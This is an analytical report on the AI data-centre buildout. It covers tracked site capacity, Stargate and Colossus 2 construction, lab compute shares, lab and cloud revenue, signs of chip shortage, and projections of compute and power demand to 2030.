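In November 2025 Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it tracked 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 per cent, according to its *AI data centers*. At the end of November 2026 it had figures for 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Its estimate of their share of delivered compute on 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

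Much of the increase in the tracked total since 2025 comes from Epoch AI finding more sites, so it is a poor measure of how fast companies are building. The half missing from the total includes many sites below 100 MW, which are less likely to attract news coverage, and foreign sites that Epoch AI has not found. It also includes most sites that opened before 2024, which Epoch AI generally leaves out.

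If the missing sites use as much power per unit of compute as the tracked ones, the world has about 44 GW of AI capacity (20.4 ÷ 0.46). Given the range for coverage, the total could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW. Older chips use more power for the same compute, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 44 GW. At the end of 2025 the total was about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

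### Why compute grows faster than power at the largest site

Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for IT power has doubled every ten (2.3-fold). The ratio of record compute to record power has therefore risen by about 40 per cent a year. AI hardware has improved in energy efficiency at roughly the same rate, so better chips account for almost all of the difference.

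The type of chip also affects which site ranks as the largest. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, mostly from Amazon's own chips. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has about a fifth less power but about a quarter more compute, because it uses newer Nvidia chips.

The compute trend is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to allow for errors in size and date, it got growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Growth is also uneven. The trend, which Epoch AI fitted in June, reaches about 1.4 million H100e in late November 2026, close to the 1.475 million now at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. But Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach about 3.5 million H100e and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million.

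### Stargate's progress

OpenAI's Stargate project shows how far construction can lag behind announcements. The table lists its seven American sites as of spring 2026, with planned capacity measured as facility power.

| Site | Planned GW | Construction began | Progress in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | 0.3 GW operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Roofing the first building |
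| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Frame and roof of the first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Some land cleared |

On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the Abilene site at 0.6 GW, because four of its eight buildings looked complete from above. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational. That matched the IT power of only two buildings, so Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW of facility power. A building can look finished while workers are still installing and testing the machines inside. Epoch AI also dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it, so the dates in its construction timelines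 may be too early.

On 10 September Oracle said that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW. At Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW of facility power per building, that is about 0.9 GW, three times the April figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings opened around 1 November, bringing the site to 824 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of facility power. The evidence for those two buildings is weaker. In March Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had seven months before it opened, so Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would also take another seven months.

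Stargate had built about an eighth of its planned capacity by November, all of it at Abilene. Epoch AI expects five of the other sites to be complete by the end of 2028. Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to its first working building and another 13 to reach 1.2 GW. At the same pace, the smaller sites would finish during 2028, but the 2.2 GW New Mexico site would take until early 2029.

The Stargate site in New Mexico may take longer than projected. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed it as under construction and projected 5.1 million H100e there by late 2028. A week later, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice because of energy delays (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Such a notice is a formal claim that events beyond a party's control are affecting a contract.

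OpenAI added to its plans in August by leasing a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. The lease covers more capacity than all seven Stargate sites combined.

### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre by both power and compute. It is also unusually well documented, because SpaceX described it in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. A satellite image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. The S-1 gives a similar figure, 210 MW, for the first group of machines, which has about 110,000 chips.

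The site had no working AI chips in early September 2025. By June 2026 it had an estimated 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and by late November it had 1,246 MW.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the larger ones in China. Huawei has published no comparable filing, so Epoch AI infers whether a building is running by looking for coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. That was about 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2 in early November, and is 5.5 per cent after Colossus 2's latest expansion.

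Colossus 2 now has about 18 times as much compute as Horinger, because it has 7.3 times the power and its Nvidia chips provide about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, mainly because it lacks what Epoch AI calls usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Comparing these two sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. Epoch AI's data include a larger Chinese site than Horinger, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. Customs records and estimates of Chinese chip production suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a roughly sevenfold gap. The Chinese share depends partly on uncertain estimates of Huawei's output.

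### Two counts of planned capacity

Epoch AI includes a future site only if construction has begun and the site has a significant chance of completion, so most of its projections extend only two or three years ahead. Two broader counts extend further ahead, but their totals are very different.

Van Nieuwerburgh uses estimates from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which combines commercial directories of data centres with maps of power lines and fibre. The second count comes from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, a November 2026 preprint by Xie, Bistline and colleagues. They compiled a worldwide list of 9,946 data centres from public records and identified those oriented towards AI.

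| | Van Nieuwerburgh | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Area | United States | World |
| Type of site | All data centres | AI-oriented data centres |
| Existing capacity | About 50 GW in early 2026 | 13.8 GW in 2024 |
| Future capacity | 36 GW under construction; plans for up to 200 GW more in 2026–2032 | 48.5 GW in total by 2030, of which 35.3 GW in the United States |

Part of the difference arises because Van Nieuwerburgh's figures include data centres that host websites and business software. Xie and colleagues count a site only if public evidence shows AI equipment or work there, or if its power, cooling and rack density resemble those of known AI sites. Only 391 of their sites qualify for 2030. They leave the rest out of the total but do not assume that those sites do no AI work.

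The two estimates also treat planned projects differently. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 GW is an upper figure based on announced and planned projects, and it runs two years past Xie and colleagues' estimate for 2030. Xie and colleagues discount unfinished projects by stage of development. Their 391 sites make up 29 per cent of the capacity they find for all data centres in 2030, which implies about 167 GW worldwide. That is less than the 250 GW the United States alone would have by 2032 if developers built everything in Van Nieuwerburgh's count.

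The preprint's starting point of 13.8 GW fits Epoch AI's chip data well. If the world's compute tripled in 2025 while efficiency improved by 40 per cent, power capacity rose about 2.1-fold. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW at the end of 2025 would then imply about 14 GW a year earlier.

But 48.5 GW looks much too low as a forecast for 2030. It is only about 60 per cent above the 30 GW at the end of 2025, and little more than the rough estimate of 44 GW for today. Companies often announce sites only two or three years before opening them, so a list made in 2026 will miss many that open in 2029 and 2030.

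The 200 GW figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because companies cancel or postpone plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the public directories of data centres also vary in completeness and accuracy. A cancelled plan does not always mean less construction. After OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

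### Capacity and actual use

Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For its 99 sites, that would be 12 to 16 GW. Xie and colleagues estimate that AI-oriented sites used 57.2 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 6.5 GW. That is only 47 per cent of those sites' 13.8 GW capacity, partly because Xie and colleagues assume that new sites take time to fill up.

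Electricity use is only a rough guide to how much useful work the chips do, since a chip waiting for data still draws power. Satellite images cannot show whether a site is training a model or serving customers. The contracts that would show which company uses a site, and how much of it, are often secret.

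## What usage, prices and revenue show about demand

The main evidence of demand for AI data centres is the revenue of the labs and cloud companies, the rental price of chips, and the contracts that buyers have signed.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, or 1.74 million H100e of the 12 to 16 million that were probably running. The five labs with the most compute together used less than half. The table gives the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with shares calculated from the higher world total.

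| Lab | Million H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 | – | 38% |

If only 12 million H100e were running, the same total would be 51 per cent of that capacity. But a longer delay between sale and installation would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, bringing the share back to just under half.

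The evidence varies a good deal from lab to lab. Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's compute on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. It multiplies this by 865 H100 equivalents per megawatt, a fairly low figure because about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Almost all of SpaceXAI's compute is at its two Colossus sites, which its parent company has described in detail.

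DeepMind's share is harder to estimate because Google also uses its chips for other things. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, and Epoch AI assumes 69 per cent of them were running. It guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of the half of the running chips that served Google's cloud business and 57 per cent of the other half. That is 46 per cent overall, or 1.58 million H100e. The estimate for Meta also depends on a guess that its AI lab used about half of the company's running chips.

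Most of Meta's other chips run the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that these systems and Meta's other uses outside its AI lab took about 0.8 million H100e. Google's internal services outside DeepMind took perhaps 0.7 million. That leaves more than 8 million H100e, around half of the computing capacity in operation, for everyone else. Epoch AI suggests that this compute went to smaller model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and systems for images, sound, biology and robotics, but it does not estimate how much each used.

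Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is the most closely watched evidence of demand, but it reflects demand for only 15 to 20 per cent of the compute running at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training rather than for serving customers, and Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget that way.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

The labs usually quote annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion at the end of March. It reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Monthly growth slowed from about 50 per cent in the first quarter to about 11 per cent between May and October.

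Anthropic's accounts support these figures. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, cites the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. The third-quarter figure equals $68 billion a year. Annualised revenue was $65 billion in July. It was $71 billion at the end of September, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

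OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, almost three times its level a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue seems to have stalled since then. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below OpenAI's target. The Journal's sources blamed a disappointing response to the model GPT-6.2.

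OpenAI's annualised figure includes a projection of how much customers will use its products, so it leaves more room for optimism than a quarter's sales. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October the company gave investors a figure of $50 billion, $20 billion lower than the one it had given a month before. The lower figure is plausible, because sales of $10 billion in a quarter equal $40 billion a year, and a company growing by half each quarter should end the quarter with sales running well above the quarter's average.

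The two labs also count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys access to an Anthropic model from Amazon, Anthropic books the whole payment as revenue and records Amazon's share as a cost. Before 2026 OpenAI booked only its 20 per cent share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, and since April it has received no share. OpenAI estimated early in 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be $22 billion rather than $30 billion under OpenAI's accounting rules. The same proportional cut today would leave Anthropic with about $59 billion, still more than OpenAI.

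### Growth at the cloud companies

Cloud revenue covers many more customers. The July-to-September growth rates below are from Yicai, and the backlogs are the contracted revenue totals given earlier.

| | Revenue | Growth on the year | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0bn | 39% | $496bn (July) |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | 48% | $677bn (all commercial products) |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% | $568bn (Alphabet) |

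AWS grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years, and Azure's growth rose from 43 per cent in the previous quarter. Google's 103 per cent growth partly reflects sales of its TPU systems to other companies. A seller can book most of a machine's price as revenue on delivery, but rent for the same machine comes in over several years, so Google's figure overstates the growth in use of its data centres.

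Together the three cloud businesses took in $110 billion in the quarter, about $39 billion more than a year earlier. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion, and OpenAI's planned compute spending of $50 billion for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter. If all of that money went to the three clouds, the two labs would account for about a fifth of their revenue. The labs could account for as much as two-fifths of the increase, because their combined compute spending averaged less than $6 billion a quarter in 2025. The true shares are lower, since the labs also rent from SpaceX, Oracle and CoreWeave.

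### Signs of shortage

The price of renting a given chip normally falls as newer ones appear. A one-year H100 contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and little more than $2 in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the trend reversed in 2026, and the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 per cent by May, most likely because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch gave the figure in passing, without a price series, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

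Individual contracts point to much higher prices for capacity at short notice. From October, Google is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. Epoch AI presumes that they are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cost $3.30 to $3.96 per chip-hour on long contracts in August 2025. The new price may cover other services, and short contracts cost more, but a threefold difference suggests that Google had few alternatives.

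Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX too, for $1.25 billion a month. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent in the third quarter, mainly because it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute.

In the spring the labs also rationed use of their products. Heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models complained in late March that they were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and the company confirmed that users would reach the limits faster at peak times. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged.

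Providers would probably set limits like these even if they had plenty of chips. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, explains that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, whereas a heavy user of ordinary web software costs little extra. A subscriber paying $20 a month can therefore use far more than $20 worth of compute. Heim thinks the companies prefer limits to higher prices. Because subscribers pay nothing extra for heavier use, the fact that they reach the limits is weak evidence of how much they would pay for more.

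Not every lab was short of chips. In May, xAI let Anthropic have all of its Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100e. At least part of the spring shortage was therefore a mismatch between which labs had customers and which had chips. In October, the largest cloud companies said the shortage was still affecting them. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the results call (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Sellers have an interest in saying this, but Azure's faster growth is consistent with the claim.

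Token counts have grown even faster than revenue. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to models from several developers, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter as a year earlier. Spending by its 500 largest customers rose nearly sevenfold. If those customers are typical, the average price per token fell by about 60 per cent while total spending rose, which is consistent with elastic demand.

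But the models improved over the same year, so lower prices cannot be the only cause of the increase. Token counts are also an uneven measure of use. A software agent that rereads a large set of files at every step can use thousands of times as many tokens as a person asking a question, and a small model needs much less compute per token than a large one. The sevenfold rise in spending is better evidence of demand.

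### Who owes the backlog

Revenue today comes from a wide range of customers, but contracted future revenue depends heavily on two, OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI still makes up about 45 per cent of Microsoft's commercial backlog, as it did in January, its share is now about $300 billion. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121 billion for hosting, about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog, and leases Google's chips through Broadcom under a separate agreement. Amazon's backlog includes both labs. OpenAI signed a contract with Amazon in February, and Anthropic expanded its own in April.

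Specialist cloud companies can depend even more heavily on a few customers. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave got 45 per cent of its revenue from one customer and 20 per cent from another. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI.

Anthropic's commitments to buy compute have grown with its sales. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that a draft of the company's prospectus listed $518 billion of compute commitments, largely non-cancellable. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counted $630 billion in seven contracts in October, 70 per cent of it non-cancellable. By November, purchase commitments and leases totalled $900.9 billion, almost all of it for compute and related infrastructure, with about half due by the end of 2030. The three totals may not cover the same kinds of contract, so they probably overstate the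 growth.

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, while Anthropic owed its suppliers $69.8 billion over the next 12 months alone. Usage fees, which customers can reduce by using the models less, made up 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. The cloud companies' long backlogs therefore depend largely on spending that businesses decide from month to month.

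Some of the labs' own contracts are flexible too. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

### Whether low prices explain the use

If the labs sell compute for less than it costs them, some of today's demand will disappear when investors stop covering the difference. This was a serious concern in the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic took in about 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. It took in $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. The spending includes research and training as well as serving customers, so Anthropic's sales as a whole no longer depend on selling compute at a loss.

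These ratios do not measure the profit on serving customers, because Anthropic's compute bill includes training and leaves out costs such as the cloud companies' share of sales. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44 per cent for the second quarter. Some products could still lose money, most obviously the flat-rate subscriptions that Heim describes, which bring in 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

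OpenAI relies much more on investors. It lost at least $10.9 billion on operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue, and it has cut prices aggressively. Much of the loss pays for research. If OpenAI still uses half of its compute to serve users, as it did in 2025, then about $6 billion of an average quarter's compute budget goes on inference, compared with $10 billion of revenue. It could probably keep serving its present customers without a subsidy, but if it stopped developing new models they might soon leave for a competitor. The research bill is, in practice, part of the cost of keeping them. (As noted earlier, some of the money that labs pay for compute also comes from its sellers.)

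Competition could lower prices further. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so extra use more than made up for the cuts. OpenAI has also cut prices, but its revenue has recently stalled. Customers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October while OpenAI's was flat.

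Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product. Such shifts matter for the buildout even when total demand keeps growing, because the compute contracts belong to particular labs. A lab that loses customers still has to pay for its reserved capacity or find someone to take it over.

### Whether buyers reserve too much

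A shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* explains that labs have to buy compute before they know how much their customers will want. A lab that buys too little loses customers to its competitors. If several labs each plan to win the same customers, their combined orders will exceed what those customers can use. These orders would push up rental prices and backlogs just as real demand does, so neither can show whether customers will use all the compute being ordered.

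Cost also limits over-ordering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that buying too much could bankrupt the company if demand fell short, and has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a time. Anthropic's limits in the spring, and its expensive short-term rentals since, suggest that it had reserved too little compute for 2026. Epoch AI points out that customers may buy chips they cannot yet install, but that this eventually becomes too expensive.

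That reasoning fits the recent past better than the commitments that run into the 2030s. Anthropic needed more compute than it had in 2026 because its revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, but it has warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

### What business customers get for their money

Businesses are buying more AI, and most keep buying it. About 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from 950 a year earlier. They paid about $2.2 million each on average. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much in total. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, much less than OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog.

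Repeat purchases on this scale are good evidence that people inside these companies find the models useful. They are weaker evidence that the models raise those companies' profits, because a company may spend heavily while it experiments or because it fears falling behind. Figures on financial and operational results are scarcer and often come from interested parties. The consultancy PwC reportedly used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but PwC also sells Claude-based services. The time saved increases profit only if the insurer handles more business or spends less on staff.

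Meta mainly uses AI to improve its own advertising, so its accounts give a more complete picture of one very large user. Its revenue rose 26 per cent in the third quarter. Excluding $9.9 billion of legal costs, operating profit rose only about 11 per cent, and free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Better recommendations probably account for some of the extra revenue, but Meta does not publish how much, and its costs include research on models that may not earn anything for years.

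## Projections of 2030 compute from past growth

The simplest way to forecast compute in 2030 is to measure how fast it has grown and assume it will keep growing at the same rate. The forecast depends heavily on that rate, because growth compounds. Doubling every year multiplies compute by 32 in five years, while tripling multiplies it by 243.

### How growth in compute breaks down

The compute that goes into one training run is the product of three things:

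training compute = cost of the chips and servers × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

Their growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts growth in spending on the largest run at about threefold a year and growth in computing per dollar at 1.3-fold, and expects runs to lengthen by about 13 per cent a year:

3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.4

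That is close to the 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI projects. The agreement doesn't test the method, because the researchers derived the spending trend from the growth in compute and the other two factors. Direct measurements of cost give lower figures. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.5-fold a year and the purchase price of leading clusters 1.9-fold. (A cluster is a group of chips that work together on one job.)

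For the world's whole supply of chips, growth in new compute equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing per dollar, regardless of how long training runs last. Hyperscalers' capex has grown by about 70 per cent a year and computing per dollar by about 30 per cent, which together imply that new compute grows about 2.2-fold a year. Estimates based on chip sales give somewhat faster growth of 2.5-fold, perhaps because AI equipment takes a rising share of capex.

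### The largest training run in 2030

Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Extending that trend, Epoch AI projects that training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times the compute used for the largest in 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion. This is at the low end of the trend, since five years of fourfold growth gives a factor of 1,024 and five years of fivefold growth gives more than 3,000.

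*AI in 2030* also gives the size of the run as 10²⁹ FLOP, a slightly different forecast. A run of that size would be 200 times as large as Grok 4's, the largest known by 2025. A run 1,000 times as large as Grok 4's would take 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This fivefold difference equals about one year's growth.

The $200 billion figure departs further from the trend. Epoch AI starts from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. Tripling that every year for five years would give roughly $730 billion, whereas reaching $200 billion takes growth of only 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI lowered the projection from about $300 billion after adding up the power that all the projected training runs would need and comparing the total with the roughly 100 GW it expected AI data centres to have worldwide in 2030. The figure therefore includes a judgement about physical limits. If spending grew 2.3-fold a year, compute would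 grow about 3.4-fold a year and reach roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, between the two figures in *AI in 2030*.

Epoch AI also considers a low scenario of $30 billion, in which AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, and a high scenario of $1 trillion, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. The low scenario already looks too low. At about $26 billion per GW, the computing equipment at SpaceX's Colossus 2 cost about $32 billion by late November 2026, although there is no evidence that a single training run has used the whole site.

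### Power for the largest run and for the world

In August 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, converted the trend in training compute into power:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

Leading chips do about 40 per cent more computing per watt each year, and longer training runs spread the same work over more days. Both reduce the power a run needs. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and runs lengthen by 40 per cent a year, power has to grow about 2.3-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 2.2-fold.

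But runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. A developer that trains one model for years will fall behind a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent range of 2025 to 2029. If runs lengthen by only 15 per cent a year, power has to grow 2.8-fold a year to sustain 4.5-fold annual growth in compute.

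The joint study projects that power for the largest training run will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies power by about 50 and the higher rate by about 200, which is why the top of the range is four times the bottom. At $26 billion of equipment per GW, a $200 billion cluster would draw 7.7 GW, which is within that range. The run could be split across sites, as Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

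The study also finds it plausible that total AI capacity will exceed 100 GW worldwide by 2030, and 50 GW in the United States, assuming the country keeps half of the world total. Both figures now look low. The world had about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so reaching 100 GW would take another 70 GW, which would cost $2.8 trillion at $40 billion per GW. That is $560 billion a year over five years, and the four largest spenders alone plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. Some of that is not for AI, but the world will probably pass 100 GW well before the end of 2030 unless spending falls.

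A projection of electricity use in *AI in 2030* has the same problem. Epoch AI expected AI data centres to use about 1.2 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, an average of 36 GW. Today's capacity, roughly estimated at 44 GW, would already use an average of 26 to 35 GW if it ran at 60 to 80 per cent.

### Whether inference will outgrow training

Epoch AI expected frontier labs to increase training and inference compute at about the same rate. A lab can often trade one for the other, because a model trained with more compute needs less compute per answer to reach the same quality. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times as much for training cuts inference compute tenfold, the lab could get the same results with 10 units for each, a total of 20 instead of 101. A lab that uses far more compute for one than for the other is probably wasting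 some of it.

More recent evidence suggests that inference is growing faster, at least for now. Most of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2024, but Epoch AI found that by 2025 inference used about half. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A lab has a strong reason to move chips from research to inference when paying customers want more tokens than it can supply.

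McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will overtake training and account for more than half of AI compute by 2030. This shift is plausible, but inference's current share is unclear. Epoch AI cites company reports that already put it at 60 to 80 per cent, while its study with EPRI splits AI power about equally between training, experiments and inference. Estimates depend on which companies they cover and whether they count experiments as training.

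Giving inference a larger share of compute would not immediately hold back the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that final training runs use only a small part of labs' research compute, so a lab can make room for a bigger run by cutting back on experiments. But the compute used by these runs cannot grow faster than the world's supply for long. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed compute, and projects that installed compute will grow 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and runs lengthen by 13 per cent a year, one run would use nearly 40 per cent of the world's compute after five years. Even if installed compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the share would be about a quarter. Several labs could not all train on that scale at once and still serve their customers.

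### How long two labs can outgrow the industry

In May 2026 Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to whole companies. The combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing faster than the world total. Suppose that they start with 20 per cent of the total, the upper estimate for the end of 2025, and grow fourfold a year while the total triples. After *t* years their share is:

0.20 × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80 per cent in five years and would reach 100 per cent after 5.6 years. The second row of the table shows the same calculation with the world total growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales.

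| Growth of world total | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |
| 2.5-fold | 20% | 32% | 51% | 82% | impossible | impossible |

With this slower growth in supply, the two labs would be using all of the world's AI compute in under three and a half years, by about spring 2029. In practice they would run out of available compute earlier. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it for their own products, and the labs would have to outbid every other customer for the rest.

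Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI in November 2026. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites gave each lab 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, which together would be roughly a quarter of the estimated 44 GW in the world, or nearly a third if the forecasts refer to IT power. OpenAI's own forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 suggests a modest slowdown. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year and, with chips becoming 40 per cent more efficient, its compute would grow about 3.5-fold.

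Once the labs have taken up the available supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the labs' compute to keep growing fourfold a year, chip makers would have to sell four times as much compute each year as the year before. If compute per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, spending would have to triple every year. In 2025 newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold on a 70 per cent increase in spending, which implies that compute per dollar improved about 1.6-fold. Even at that rate, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year.

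The earlier figure of $8 trillion for 2030 is based on capex doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027. If capex grew 2.5-fold each year instead, it would reach nearly $16 trillion in 2030, about 14 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI expects the labs' growth to slow, the labs to dominate the industry, or both.

### A forecast in which growth slows

Daan Juijn and colleagues wrote Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (June 2026) for a scenario about Europe's place in AI. They started from the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of 435 GW by 2030 and lowered it. They expect growth in AI power capacity to slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the world would have 373 GW. Dividing that by 1.25 gives roughly 300 GW for 2030, three times the level that the EPRI study found plausible.

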